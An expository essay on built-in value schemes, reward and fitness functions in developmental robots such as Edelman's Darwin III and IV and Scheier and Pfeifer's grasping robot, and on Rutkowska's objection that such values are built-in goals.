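# Built-in values and the origin of new goals in robots and infants

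## Values, goals and fitness functions in learning robots

A self-organising robot develops organised behaviour through its own activity and learning, not from a programmed sequence of actions. Its designer still has to supply some measure of success, since a machine that moves at random has no tendency to settle on one movement over another. Two imaginary robot arms illustrate the two main ways designers have done this.

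One robot arm starts by flailing. Whenever the touch sensor at its fingertip hits a ball, a signal inside the robot strengthens whichever connections were active just before the hit. After enough chance hits, the arm reaches for the ball. A second arm learns nothing during its working life. Its designer generated a batch of random controllers (the networks that turn sensor readings into movements), scored each one on how often it touched the ball, copied the best with small random changes, and repeated the cycle for many generations. The final controller also reaches for the ball.

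An onlooker could not tell the two arms apart when both are working normally, but they may behave differently if an elbow joint is bent out of shape. The learning arm will miss at first, but as long as its movements still vary a little, it will sometimes hit the ball, which will trigger its internal signal and improve its aim. The bred arm may well keep missing, because only the designer's scoring program, which is outside the arm, counted contact as a success.

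Can an inner measure like the first arm's lead a robot or an infant to goals that nobody built in? Answering this requires distinguishing several similar notions and knowing why people wanted such robots.

### Why researchers stopped programming the behaviour

Classical artificial intelligence treated a mind as a program that manipulates symbols standing for things in the world. The developmental psychologist Rutkowska (1996), in *Computation, Dynamics and Sensory-Motor Development*, called the resulting systems brittle: one that plays good chess halts when given a different game, and nobody seemed able to put all the knowledge and rules that flexible behaviour needs into a single system. Neural networks that learned from examples did better on some tasks, but they needed someone to mark their outputs right or wrong, so the experimenter practically became the network's environment.

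In the 1980s and 1990s several researchers proposed starting from small but complete creatures instead. Lungarella, Metta and colleagues (2003), in *Developmental robotics*, trace the idea to Masao Toda and Valentino Braitenberg. In 1982 Toda suggested studying "fungus eaters", simple creatures with everything they need to function in the real world. In 1984 Braitenberg argued for a psychology in which researchers build their subjects in order to understand them. Rodney Brooks then argued that a robot does not need a detailed inner model of its surroundings, because it can look again whenever it needs to.

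Edelman (1993), in *Neural Darwinism*, had a biological reason for the same choice. Brains of one species differ greatly in their fine wiring, so a fixed program of movements might work in one nervous system and fail in another. The world also reaches a newborn animal without labels that divide it into objects and events. Edelman's group therefore specified the anatomy of Darwin III, a simulated eye and arm with built-in rewards for seeing and touching, and left its behaviour open. Many builders had also concluded that connecting sensors to motors by hand was too hard for anything beyond trivial robots, which left them with learning or breeding, the methods of the two lines of research.

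An older question, from the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, lay behind the engineering. Piaget held that the structures of a child's knowledge come to seem necessary only at the end of their development and, in a line that Rutkowska quotes, "do not involve any antecedent programming". She asks what kind of process leads to outcomes that look predictable but that nothing has fixed in advance. Nearly every infant finds a way to move around and grasp things, but the way varies. Some sit cross-legged and pull themselves along with their arms, and children whose limbs were damaged before birth by the drug thalidomide grasp things with their legs and feet.

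Piaget explained the regularity by the child's activity in its surroundings. He rejected the views that the outcome is in the child from birth or that the child copies it from the environment. In *Reassessing Piaget's Theory of Sensorimotor Intelligence*, Rutkowska sums up his position as one on which knowledge is "prefigured in neither the world nor the centralized mind." She also describes the opposing views of the linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Chomsky thought development was closer to growth, which follows an inner course that experience triggers and only partly shapes. Fodor argued that if a child thinks in an inborn language of thought, it is hard to see how the child could ever acquire a truly novel concept.

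Robots seemed well suited to studying this dispute, because the builder of a robot knows what went into it. If an outcome appears that the builder did not put in, it is at least a working example of Piaget's view. But something has to steer the learning, and whatever steers it may already contain the outcome. Rutkowska herself raised this objection to robots that learn to grasp and push.

### Value scheme, reward function, fitness function and goal

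A value scheme is a built-in rule that marks certain sensory or bodily states as good and strengthens whatever activity led to them. Its moment-to-moment output, which controls how much the connections change, is the value signal. In a bare-bones version, the change in a connection from unit *i* to unit *j* is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \, v(t) \, e_{ij}(t)$$

where $v(t)$ is the value signal, $e_{ij}(t)$ is a fading trace of how active the connection has recently been, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. When the value signal is zero, nothing changes. Edelman's own example is the value "seeing is better than not seeing". As a rule for a network it becomes: when strong stimulation reaches the centre of the retina, strengthen the connections that were active just before. The rule contains no instructions for moving the eye.

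Rohde and Di Paolo, in *"Value Signals" and Adaptation*, describe such an arrangement as the internal generation of a reinforcement signal. One part of the robot produces movements without any information about what is good, while a separate part judges what is good but does not learn from its own judgments. Lungarella and colleagues describe small clusters of neurons that may play the second role in real brains. Their fibres reach most of the brain, and they broadcast a brief, uniform signal when something novel, painful or rewarding happens.

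Krichmar and Hwu (2022), in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, define a robot's value system as a basic assumption about what is good and bad for its health and well-being. They concede, however, that artificial values remain disconnected from the robot's body, with no hunger or fatigue behind them as there is in an animal. They suggest tying a robot's hunger to its battery level, which would begin to connect its values to its body.

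In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, a reward function assigns a number to each state or action. The agent learns to act so that these numbers add up to a large total over time. A value scheme is a reward function inside the robot that uses the robot's own sensors. Other reward functions are in the surrounding software; for example, a program may give the agent a point for winning a game.

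A fitness function is a score that a designer computes from outside for each candidate controller in order to decide which ones to keep and copy. Rohde and Di Paolo bred a small two-wheeled robot to drive towards a light, and the part of their score that rates the driving is a typical specimen:

$$F_D = \frac{1-M^2}{T}\int_0^T \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{d(t)}{d(t_0)}\right)dt$$

Here $T$ is the length of the trial, $d(t)$ is the distance between the robot and the light, and $d(t_0)$ is that distance when the light last moved. The integral is larger the sooner the robot approaches the light and the longer it stays close. $M$ measures how unequally the two wheels turn over the trial, so a robot that mostly spins loses points. The robot's light sensors detect only whether there is light within range, so they cannot measure $d(t)$. The experimenters can measure it because they run the simulation,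 and they can include anything they can measure in a fitness function, even if the robot could never sense it.

A goal, finally, is a state that an agent's behaviour is organised to bring about, so that the agent corrects its course when something disturbs it. If the trained arm is knocked sideways in mid-reach and swings back towards the ball, touching the ball is its goal. This standard is weak enough that a thermostat meets it. Piaget used a stricter one. He looked for signs that an infant anticipates the end before choosing the means, and found them towards the end of the first year. The advantage of the weaker standard is that we can apply it to a robot and a six-month-old without first settling what either has in mind.

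Four questions separate the terms.

| | Who wrote it? | Where does the computation happen? | When does it act? | What does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value scheme | The designer, in the place of evolution | Inside the robot, from its own sensors | During the robot's life | The strength of connections |
| Reward function | Usually the designer | Inside the agent or in the surrounding software | During the agent's life | How the agent chooses actions |
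| Fitness function | The designer | Outside the robot | Between generations | Which controllers leave copies |
| Goal | A programmer, or possibly nobody | In the agent's ongoing control of its behaviour | From moment to moment | The next movement |

Researchers choose a robot's value scheme much as they choose a fitness function. Edelman presents values as the residue of earlier evolution, but he also calls them arbitrary in any given version of Darwin III, and his group chose them. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that in artificial intelligence an engineer provides the reward function, whereas theories of animal learning trace motivation back to evolution. This comparison slightly overstates how directly evolution supplies motivation, since *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that nature does not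 define a reward function for anyone. Evolution must somehow have produced creatures with preferences.

The same line of code, "one point if the fingertip touches the ball", could be used in either arm of the comparison. In the learning arm, it would run inside the robot and change the responsible connections at the moment of contact. In the bred arm, it would run outside the robot and add up points over a whole trial, giving a single score for the entire controller without showing which connections contributed to it. Learning and evolution can also work together. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) calls a reward function aligned with evolution when an agent that maximises its reward thereby maximises its fitness, and describes evolution as slowly producing this alignment while learning takes place within each life.

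The table's last row matters most for what follows. On its first day, the learning arm already has its value scheme but has no goal, and it only flails. It acquires a goal later, through learning, and whether that goal always matches the state the scheme marks as good has to be checked case by case. The goal and the value scheme are easy to confuse in reinforcement learning, where the standard account of having a goal is maximising a reward. In *A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning*, Merrick (2010) separates the two by definition. A value system signals that something important has occurred and triggers the formation of goals, which a different part of the robot then pursues.

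### What could be new about a new goal

A robot that does something its designer did not program can be described as having a new goal, but other descriptions are possible and usually credit the robot with less.

A learning robot may have a new skill, which is a new way of reaching a state that already had value. Similarly, a child who likes biscuits discovers that a spoon handle will lift the lid of the tin.

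An agent may have a derived goal, a state it seeks because experience has linked that state to something already valued. For example, a child who wants a tin from a kitchen cupboard may come to want the stool under the cupboard, because standing on it puts the tin within reach. One mechanism for this is acquired value, the power of a once neutral stimulus to trigger the value signal. Friston, Tononi and colleagues (1994), in *Value-dependent selection in the brain*, proposed that neutral cues gain this power when learning also modifies the inputs to the value system.

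A robot may also have picked a new goal within a fixed goal space, which is the set of goals that an agent can represent using its built-in description of outcomes. For example, a robot that describes outcomes by the position of a ball on a table can aim to put the ball on a spot that no engineer ever considered, but it cannot aim to make the ball spin. This raises a doubt similar to Fodor's about concepts, namely whether an agent can want anything that its original vocabulary of outcomes could not express.

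The most demanding case is a new final value. This is a state that no built-in criterion specifies but that the agent seeks for its own sake, even after the original reward is gone. For example, someone who starts saving money to buy a house may still love watching the balance rise decades later, when they have nothing left to buy.

A researcher can test this by removing the original reward and checking whether the agent still seeks the state. If the child no longer likes biscuits and leaves the stool in its corner, the stool was a derived goal.

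The removal test is easy to get wrong in both directions. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) uses the example of two students, one who does her mathematics homework for the grade and one who does it because it is interesting. If grades were abolished, presumably only the second would carry on. This would not yet show that mathematics has become a new final value for her. An inborn taste for interesting things might explain it just as well, and abolishing grades would not remove that built-in criterion, so the tester has to know what else was built in.

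Tests on robots can mislead in the opposite way. In the learning rule above, connections change only while the value signal is above zero. If the signal is cut after training, every connection freezes and the arm keeps reaching for the ball indefinitely. It persists only because the robot can no longer learn anything, including that the ball has stopped mattering. A fair test would let the connections keep changing, offer the arm another source of value, and give it time. Cutting the signal before training shows only whether the robot needed the signal to learn, not whether it still depends on the signal afterwards.

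The question about built-in values therefore has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is whether a robot with a built-in value scheme can come to pursue states that its designer neither named nor foresaw. A derived goal would be enough for a yes, and so would an unforeseen choice within a fixed goal space. The strong form is whether such a robot can come to seek something for its own sake that no built-in criterion names, and keep seeking it after the original reward is gone. A robot with many unexpected goals would still fail the strong version if it would drop all of them without its original built-in value.

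Both forms apply to infants and to bred robots, whose fitness criterion is not part of the robot itself. Evidence is harder to get for infants, because nobody can list what evolution built in or disconnect it.

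## Darwin III, a simulated eye and arm rewarded for seeing and touching

Edelman's group built Darwin III to show that a nervous system can organise its own behaviour if it starts with varied connections and a few built-in values. *Synthetic neural modeling* (Reeke, Sporns and Edelman, 1990) describes a series of simulated automata that began with a study of pattern recognition, and whose early models could not act on their surroundings. In *Categorization automata employing neuronal group selection with reentry*, a patent on an automaton of the Darwin III type, Edelman and Reeke count movement among the automaton's advances because its actions change what it senses next.

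### Variation first, selection afterwards

The theory behind the robot is neuronal group selection, which Edelman first proposed in 1978. It applies Darwin's idea of variation and selection to a single brain. A group consists of hundreds or thousands of strongly interconnected neurons. As the brain develops, cells divide, migrate and die in ways that genes do not fully determine, so each individual ends up with many groups that differ in their fine wiring. Later, the animal's behaviour strengthens some connections and weakens others. A successful group gains stronger connections, rather than reproducing as an organism would, and becomes more likely to respond to similar signals.

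This kind of selection needs variety. Edelman and Reeke use the term degeneracy for a stock of differently built groups that can do the same job, and they distinguish it from redundancy, which means having identical spares. Because the groups differ, there is some chance that one already responds roughly as it should to an unfamiliar object, whereas identical spares would all respond in the same way.

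The theory also requires a body, since Edelman holds that perception depends on action. Saxon (1991), in *Simulating Sensorimotor Systems with Cortical Topology*, supports a similar view by citing Held and Hein's finding that kittens learned to guide their movements by sight only when changes in what they saw depended systematically on their own movements.

### An eye, an arm and some moving shapes

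Darwin III existed only as a simulation on a supercomputer. It stayed in one place and had a single movable eye and an arm with four joints. Touch sensors covered the last segment of the arm, and other cells registered the positions of the joints. Objects of various shapes appeared and moved across its field of view. One random number generator chose and moved the objects, and another drove the initial activity of the nervous system, which helped the designers avoid steering the result.

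The designers programmed the anatomy in some detail. The automaton in the patent has 5,747 simulated neurons of 62 types, with 153,252 connections between them. In the part that controls the eye, a sheet of 256 cells registers where an object lies in the field of view, and 36 motor cells, nine for each direction, turn the eye right, left, up or down. Every cell in the sheet connects to every motor cell, which makes 9,216 connections. The designers specified these connections but gave them random starting strengths, so an untrained eye may turn in any direction when an object appears at the upper left.

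### From a chance movement to a habit

At first the eye moves more or less at random. Every connection that helped produce a movement keeps a fading trace of its activity, which Edelman and Reeke call a "modifying substance". Now and then a movement brings an object towards the centre of the retina. This excites a separate value network, whose cells respond weakly to objects at the edge of the visual field and strongly to objects in the middle. The network's output reaches all the connections between the visual sheet and the motor cells at once, but it strengthens only those that still carry a trace. The next time an object appears in the same place, the eye is slightly more likely to make the same movement.

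The trace is necessary because the value signal comes late. By the time an object reaches the centre of the retina, the cells that turned the eye may have stopped firing. Without a local record of their activity, the signal could not act selectively on the connections that produced the movement.

As in the simple rule from the previous section, the size of each weight change is the learning rate times the value signal times the trace of recent activity. The full rule in the patent adds thresholds and takes account of the receiving cell. In one version, when a value signal is present, a connection grows stronger if the cells at both ends were active and weaker if only one was.

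Darwin III's value signal is less simple than Edelman's slogan "seeing is better than not seeing" suggests. Edelman and Reeke compute it as the change in value since the previous time step, smoothed over a short period, much like the children's game in which a searcher hears "warmer" or "colder". Rutkowska writes that Darwin III ignores failed arm movements rather than punishing them, but in the patent a negative value weakens the connections that drive the arm.

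A small calculation shows how an eye could learn to foveate, or bring an object onto the centre of its retina. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Darwin III. Suppose an object lies to the right of centre. One visual cell that responds to it connects to a "turn right" cell and a "turn left" cell, each with a strength of 0.5. Noise decides which of the two fires, with odds proportional to the strengths, so the eye is equally likely to turn either way. The learning rate is 0.2. A trace starts at 1 and halves with each time step, and the value signal arrives one step after the movement, when the trace is 0.5. Stimulation of the central retina is 0.1 while the object is off to the side, 0.9 when it is in the middle, and 0 when it is out of view.

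| Chance movement | Central stimulation | Value signal | Weight change | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye turns left and loses the object | 0.1 to 0 | −0.1 | 0.2 × −0.1 × 0.5 = −0.01 | "Turn left": 0.49 |
| Eye turns right and centres the object | 0.1 to 0.9 | +0.8 | 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = +0.08 | "Turn right": 0.58 |

After these two movements, the chance of a right turn is about 54%. After ten hits and ten misses, the strengths are 1.3 and 0.4, and the chance is about 76%. Once the eye rests on the object, central stimulation stops changing, so the value signal drops to zero and the connections stay as they are.

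The rule can also strengthen the wrong connection. Suppose the "turn left" cell had fired two steps before the successful movement, too weakly to shift the eye. Its trace would still be 0.125 when the value signal arrived, and its connection would gain 0.02. The useful connection gains four times as much and still becomes stronger than the other, but such accidents affect how quickly each connection grows. In Darwin III, every visual cell has 36 such connections, and cells for different parts of the visual field have to acquire different biases.

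Piaget observed a similar loop in children and called it a circular reaction. Saxon's example is an infant who flails, rings a bell by accident, flails again to bring back the sound, and gradually drops the movements that don't help. Darwin III also progresses from flailing to a precise movement. But the infant presumably has no inborn value for bells. Darwin III might hit a bell while reaching for it, but it would learn to ring one for its sound only if someone had first built a value network that responded to ringing.

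### How much the two values specify

The foveation value specifies only stimulation and a place on the retina, not any kind of object, direction of movement or muscle. In the patent, each value cell receives one connection from the entire visual field, another from the central 15% and another from the central 3%. An object in the middle therefore excites the cell through all three.

This arrangement still helps the eye a good deal. The response grows as an object nears the centre, so a movement that goes only part of the way can also bring some reward. If only a direct hit counted, no movement would be rewarded until one happened to centre the object by chance.

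The reaching value favors having the hand near an object, and it requires more preparation. One network responds to the sight of the automaton's own hand and another to the sight of objects. Both send signals to a third network, whose cells fire strongly only when they receive signals from both. The closer the hand is to the object, the more the signals overlap and the higher the value. The reward is therefore for bringing the hand visibly close to an object, though touch usually follows. Contact then damps the cells that drive the arm.

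To build this value, the designers had to give the robot a way to tell its hand from everything else, and decide that the hand was the part that mattered and should be near objects. They left open which joints should bend, by how much and in what order. If Darwin III had a usable foot, it would not be rewarded for touching an object with that foot, whereas some children whose arms did not develop learn to grasp with their feet.

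Edelman and Reeke also allow for a value calculated from the distance between hand and object. In a simulation, the program could look up this distance directly, as the fitness function for the light-seeking robot does. The overlapping visual networks are a better test of self-organisation because they work from what the eye sees.

### Tracking, reaching and sorting

After enough experience with moving objects, the eye of Darwin III makes well-aimed jumps and fine tracking movements, and it will follow any object. In Edelman's plots of arm movements from the same starting position, the tip of the arm wanders in many directions before training and moves towards the target afterwards, though its path still varies from one attempt to the next.

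Learning to reach is hard because many different postures can put the hand in the same place. A position on a flat surface takes two numbers to describe, but the arm has four joint angles, so geometry alone does not determine which posture to use. The Russian physiologist Nikolai Bernstein had raised this problem about human movement. In 1993 Olaf Sporns and Edelman, at the Neurosciences Institute, offered an answer in *Solving Bernstein's problem*, published in *Child Development*.

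Their answer was to select from a repertoire of spontaneous gestures that the arm begins with. The value signal strengthens the gestures that bring the hand closer to the object. In the patent, a second circuit, modelled on the cerebellum, learns which gestures suit the arm's posture and the target's position, and learns to suppress unsuitable ones before they reach the muscles. The designers therefore do not need to calculate the joint angles for a reach. Edelman and Reeke add that the arm could also find energy-efficient movements if value fell in proportion to the energy used. The designers would have to add this requirement, but they would not have to work out the movements that met it.

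Darwin III shows that selection can solve Bernstein's problem for a simulated arm with four joints. Infants may solve it differently, but according to Schoner (2019), little is known about how the problem is solved during development.

Darwin III also learned to sort objects. When the arm touches something, it straightens into a fixed posture and traces the object's edge. Some visual cells respond to line segments, which lets the robot detect stripes, while cells that receive joint-position signals respond to smooth or bumpy outlines. The visual and joint networks exchange signals, and when the arm finishes tracing, their combined activity can trigger a flailing movement that swats the object away. Edelman's group presented 55 objects, with eight trials for each, and recorded how often the arm flailed. Darwin III separated striped, bumpy objects of various shapes from those that were smooth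 or had no stripes.

Edelman points out that no explicit program drove this behaviour and that the values did not specify the categories. But the designers supplied the detectors for line segments and bumpy outlines, and swatting is a built-in reflex, so the sorting is less open-ended than it sounds. According to Edelman and Reeke, training could make the machine reject other categories, but its set of features would stay the same.

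When Edelman's group removed the value networks, the automata showed no convergent behaviour. Rutkowska stresses that without its value scheme Darwin III fails to learn to reach at all, rather than learning more slowly. This is partly unsurprising, since the learning rule changes nothing without a value signal. Still, reaching failed to develop even in a world with little more than an arm and an object, where one might have expected it to develop anyway.

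### Darwin IV and the coloured blocks

Edelman conceded that the same people had designed both Darwin III's nervous system and the objects it encountered, and that they might have matched one to the other without noticing. The simulated world was also so simple and specialised that Darwin III's behaviour was hard to compare with an animal's.

To remedy this, the group kept the nervous system in the computer but replaced the simulated body and world with real ones. *Synthetic neural modeling applied to a real-world artifact* (Edelman, Reeke and colleagues, 1992) describes Darwin IV, a simulated brain that controlled a wheeled machine called NOMAD by radio. NOMAD stood about a metre high and had a camera for an eye and a snout with an electromagnet. Donnett and Smithers also considered a scheme based on the group's theory for an experimental two-link arm that had to hit an object within its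 reach.

Darwin IV started with reflexes and several sensor-guided ways of moving. Training strengthened some of these and combined them into longer sequences. The robot learned to track a randomly moving light, and then to approach coloured blocks and collect them at a home position. The blocks also differed in how well they conducted electricity. The snout could detect this on contact and supplied the value signals. After a series of contacts, Darwin IV sorted the blocks by colour, wherever they lay.

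The robot can see a block's colour from a distance but has to touch the block to sense its conductivity. Because the two went together, colour gained a significance it did not have at the start and came to guide what the robot did with a block. Edelman reports that the behaviour does not occur when the value circuits are cut or interfered with, but he does not say whether this was done before or after training. If a trained robot stopped sorting when its value circuits were disrupted, it would depend on them for more than learning. He also describes no trial that reversed the link between colour and conductivity, which would have shown whether the preference followed the value or had become a fixed habit.

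### What the designers claimed, and what was new

The designers' main claim is that a value marks a result as good but doesn't specify how to reach it. This holds for both the eye and the arm. According to the patent, such a machine can therefore adapt to changes in its own mechanics without anyone reprogramming it.

Edelman also stresses that no outside observer measures the robot's errors. Darwin III's own circuits broadcast a single signal, which indicates that things have improved but not what the robot should have done. This differs from learning through a teacher's corrections, although the designers still chose the values. Edelman (2007) drew a similar contrast for later machines in this line, which learn to categorise signals from their surroundings without prior instructions.

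Edelman also notes that no two versions of Darwin III behave identically, because their initial connections and the sequence of objects vary. He adds, however, that their behaviour tends to converge in the directions that their values and anatomy favour. The versions therefore differ mostly in how they reach and track. For example, two versions may bend their arms differently but still end up with the hand near the object.

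Tracking and reaching are new skills. Tracking, at least, is also a goal by the weak standard of correcting course after a disturbance, because the eye follows an object when it moves. But both skills bring about states that the values already marked as good. The eye has its own value for foveation and would still learn it without the arm, so foveation is not derived from the goal of reaching, even though the reaching system directs the hand towards the object the eye is looking at.

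Darwin IV comes closer to having a derived goal. If it seeks out blocks of one colour because contact with similar blocks has produced a value signal, it has a goal that its built-in value does not specify. If it only handles the blocks differently once it reaches them, it has learned a useful cue and a new skill. Neither case is evidence of a new final value, because nobody showed that the robot would still value colour after colour stopped predicting conductivity.

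Rutkowska reports that Darwin III's designers accepted that it could not acquire new values. Later robots in the series were less limited, because stimuli that were once neutral could come to trigger the value signal. Rutkowska's own, more basic objection was that the values Darwin III started with already looked a lot like goals.

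## A robot that learns to grasp and push, and the objection that its values are built-in goals

Rutkowska raised her objection against both Darwin III and a physical robot. Christian Scheier and Rolf Pfeifer, working in Zurich, described the robot in 1995 in *Classification as Sensorimotor Co-ordination*. It learned to distinguish objects it could grasp, objects it could push, and objects best ignored. According to Rutkowska, it had separate, explicit value schemes for grasping and pushing.

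### How the robot learned which objects to lift

Pfeifer and Scheier (1998), in *Representation in Natural and Artificial Agents*, describe a simpler version of the task, in which only lifting was rewarded. The robot was a Khepera, a round research robot about 5 cm across, with eight infrared sensors that had a range of about 5 cm. Its arm swung between vertical and horizontal and ended in a gripper that could only open or close. A light barrier in the gripper detected whether it held anything.

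The robot drove around a flat arena with 15 small cylinders, 1.5 cm across, and 15 large ones, 4 cm across. Its task was to bring the small ones to a home base. Whenever the robot picked up a cylinder, a signal strengthened the sequence of sensing and movement that had come just before. The large cylinders were too heavy to lift, so they never triggered the signal.

It is hard to judge an object's size from infrared readings. The Khepera robot has eight infrared sensors, each of which gives about 1,000 different readings. That makes roughly 10²⁴ combinations, and the same cylinder produces different readings from every distance and angle. Stefano Nolfi had recorded the readings that a Khepera got from walls and small cylinders at 180 orientations and 20 distances, and had trained networks to tell the two apart. Networks without a middle layer of units classified only 22% of the readings correctly,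 and those with a middle layer classified 35%. Many readings came from positions where the object was out of range or behind the robot, but the networks also failed at some positions very close to the object.

Pfeifer and Scheier avoided this problem by making the robot move around each object. Three reflexes ran all the time: drive forward, turn away from obstacles, and turn slightly towards anything at its side. Together they made the robot circle whatever it came across. While it circles, its infrared readings hardly change, and how fast it turns depends on the cylinder's size. If it keeps a gap of 1 cm, its centre follows a circle with a radius of 4.25 cm around a small cylinder and 5.5 cm around a large one, so at the same speed it turns about 29% faster around the small one. In a statistical test, readings from randomly chosen positions varied along four independent dimensions, whereas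 readings from a circling robot varied along only one.

At first the robot tried to pick up every cylinder it met, but over time it stopped trying with the large ones. The value scheme contained no information about size. It responded to lifting, and which cylinders the robot could lift depended on their weight and the strength of its arm. With a stronger motor, the same value scheme would presumably have taught the robot to collect both sizes. Telling the cylinders apart was therefore a new skill, but it served a state that already had value, namely having an object in the gripper.

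### Why slapping and shaking could not become habits

Infants readily start to slap and shake the things they handle. Rutkowska points out that Scheier and Pfeifer's robot could physically do both, and that random variation in its movements might produce these actions. Yet she sees "no chance" that either would enter its repertoire, because only grasping and pushing had value schemes.

Suppose the robot has lifted a cylinder and random noise makes its arm jerk up and down. This produces nothing the robot values, so the connections that caused the movement don't change, and the robot is no more likely to shake the cylinder again than it was before. By contrast, an infant who shakes a rattle by accident will often do it again.

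The robot could learn to slap a cylinder, but only as an accompaniment to grasping. If it happened to slap one just before gripping it, the signal for the grasp would strengthen the slap a little too. If the slap began to knock cylinders out of reach, it would lead to fewer signals than a clean approach and would probably disappear. Infants, by contrast, will happily slap things they could never pick up, such as a table.

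In a 1996 report, Rutkowska used this example in one of four objections to value schemes. She returned to the subject in *What's Value Worth?*, a paper for the 1997 European Conference on Artificial Life. She asks whether a value scheme is a "ghost in the machine", a small remnant of the inner controller that self-organisation was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A built-in goal with a stop rule

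Rutkowska argues that a value scheme is a goal. Someone who watches a trained Darwin III would say that its task is to bring its hand to an object. The designers built that description into the robot as a value scheme, which detects when the robot has reached the described state and treats that state as good. She thinks the scheme therefore acts as a "stop rule" that determines when activity has achieved its end. She concludes that development looks predetermined if the designers described the outcome in advance and built a detector for it.

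She acknowledges that value schemes differ from the goals of classical artificial intelligence. A classical program with the goal "hand at the object" would search for actions that lead there and plan their order. A value scheme only affects which movements become more likely after they have happened. It doesn't select or plan them.

The idea of a stop rule fits Darwin III well, because the robot's value signal drops to zero when the hand stops getting closer, and contact damps the cells that drive the arm. The idea fits the lifting robot less well, since picking up a cylinder is only a step towards bringing it home. But the argument works without a stop rule, because its main premise is that the designer chose an outcome and built in a way of recognising it, which is true of both robots.

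A value that specifies an end state limits which behaviour learning will favour, but it doesn't fix the behaviour. Darwin III's value for reaching didn't specify how the joints should bend, and the lifting value didn't specify which cylinders to pick up, although both determined what counted as success.

Even that limit can work differently from what the designer intended. Rohde and Di Paolo bred their simulated robot to seek light and to estimate its own performance. In the robot they analysed, the estimate was about 0.8 when only the left sensor detected light, 0.5 when both did, and close to zero otherwise. This odd rule worked because the robot kept the light in view of both sensors for much of its approach and then circled it anticlockwise, with the light on its left.

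Rohde and Di Paolo then kept the rule for the estimate fixed, used the estimate in place of the fitness function, and let only the three connections from the sensors to the motors evolve. After 50 generations, the robot avoided the light. The estimate was high only when light reached the left sensor and not the right, and the robot could achieve this without staying near the light. They call this change semantic drift because the estimate no longer indicated what it had before.

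The experiment used breeding in place of learning, so a robot that learned within its lifetime might drift more slowly or not at all. The experiment still shows that a fixed value can favour behaviour its designer did not foresee. This only partly answers Rutkowska's objection, because the light-avoiding robot had found another way to get a high score from the same estimate and had not come to value anything new.

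### What evolution is left to explain

Darwin III's designers emphasise the robot's individual history, but they also assume that evolution supplied its values, and the robot never learns to reach without them. Rutkowska calls this "buck passing to evolution". She infers that evolution may contribute more than the theory suggests, in which case the theory also needs to explain how the value schemes evolved.

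She supports the point by comparing value schemes with two other tools that depend on a designer. One is the feedback an experimenter gives a neural network about its outputs, as in back propagation, which uses the network's errors to adjust its connections. The other is the fitness function. In each case, someone who knows the task chooses the standard of success, and that standard determines which connections the process favours.

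Rutkowska also notices a tension in the work of researchers who breed robots. The roboticists Cliff, Harvey and Husbands denied that real evolution is an orthodox process of optimisation, or that today's animals are solutions to problems from their species' distant past. Researchers with such reservations still used fitness functions because their robots would not otherwise acquire the desired behaviour.

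The comparison is fair about the choice of standard but less fair about how much help the learner gets, because back propagation, unlike a value scheme, uses the correct output.

The disconnection experiment also doesn't show how much the value scheme contributes to learning. Darwin III would also fail to learn to reach if its arm never moved by chance or if it never saw an object, so its random movements and surroundings are as necessary as its values. The failure to learn without a value scheme shows that the scheme matters, but not that it already contains the result.

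The demand for an evolutionary explanation is reasonable, but every theory of development starts with something inherited. Piaget's starts with simple schemes for sensing and moving. Rutkowska's reassessment of his theory calls these schemes opaque, because he describes them almost entirely in terms of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. What a theory attributes to evolution also matters. An inherited value for pushing things is harder to defend than an inherited liking for food, which animals need to avoid starving. In Scheier and Pfeifer's robot, no evolutionary process produced the value for pushing.

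The objection is most serious when the value and the behaviour have nearly the same description. Saying that infants learn to grasp because evolution gave them a value for grasping explains little. It would explain more to say that evolution gave them a liking for the feel of objects in the mouth, if someone could show that infants have this liking and that it leads to grasping.

### The chicks that pecked through prisms

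A newly hatched chick pecks over a wide area and rarely hits a grain, but within a couple of weeks its pecks converge on the grain. In 1956 the psychologist Eckhard Hess reported a test of whether this improvement came from learning to aim. He fitted newly hatched chicks with prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. Their pecks also clustered more tightly over time, but to one side of the grain.

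Rutkowska takes the result to suggest that chicks hatch with a working connection between what they see and where they peck, and that experience steadies the movement but doesn't establish the connection. Chicks also favour grain-sized objects of a particular shape from the outset, which fits her interpretation.

She argues that Darwin III's training records resemble the chicks', with arm movements that start out scattered and later converge on the object. Since the chicks probably had the basic coordination all along, Darwin III's records alone cannot show that it acquired a new ability. It might only have tuned one that its designers had given it. She adds that the designers accepted that its training involved no radical restructuring of the kind many psychologists mean by development.

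The argument is sound about the records, but Darwin III's design gives further evidence. The connections that control its eye start with random strengths, so the eye has no inborn aim to refine. Its reaching value depends on how close together it sees its hand and an object. If a prism shifted both images by the same amount, they would still overlap most when the hand was really at the object. A Darwin III that wore a prism throughout its training should learn to reach accurately, whereas the chicks kept pecking to one side. Some of its coordination was there from the start, because its designers gave it a repertoire of spontaneous gestures and a network with the right parts connected, but its aim would come from learning.

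The lifting robot is more like the chicks. It tried to pick up every cylinder from the beginning, so it did not learn how to grasp in this version of the task. Its designers also supplied the reflexes that made it circle. It learned only which cylinders were worth trying to pick up.

Pfeifer and Scheier propose a thought experiment that resembles the prism test. If someone moved all of a trained robot's infrared sensors to one side and left its network unchanged, the robot could no longer tell the cylinders apart. Further learning might not fully repair the damage. The robot could still find out which cylinders it could lift by trying, but circling depends on suitably placed sensors and built-in reflexes.

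Still, the robot's learning did more than refine its movements. Rutkowska explains that ecological psychologists, who study perception in terms of what surroundings allow an animal to do, hold that infants can see from the outset that a solid object about the size of their hand is graspable. The robot, however, had to find out which cylinders it could grasp by trying to lift them. So the objection that this learning was mere tuning applies to its grasping movement, but not to its ability to tell the two sizes of cylinder apart.

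### Can a movement last without a value signal?

Rutkowska objects that value schemes have a "restrictive semantics", meaning that each value is tied to a particular behaviour. Scheier and Pfeifer's robot had one value for grasping and one for pushing, and Darwin III's value for reaching even specified the body part. Infants come to repeat so many kinds of action, such as slapping and shaking, that there surely cannot be a separate value for each. Rutkowska concludes that if values guide infants, most of those values must be less closely tied to particular behaviours. She accepts that development may need "some form of reinforcement-like value".

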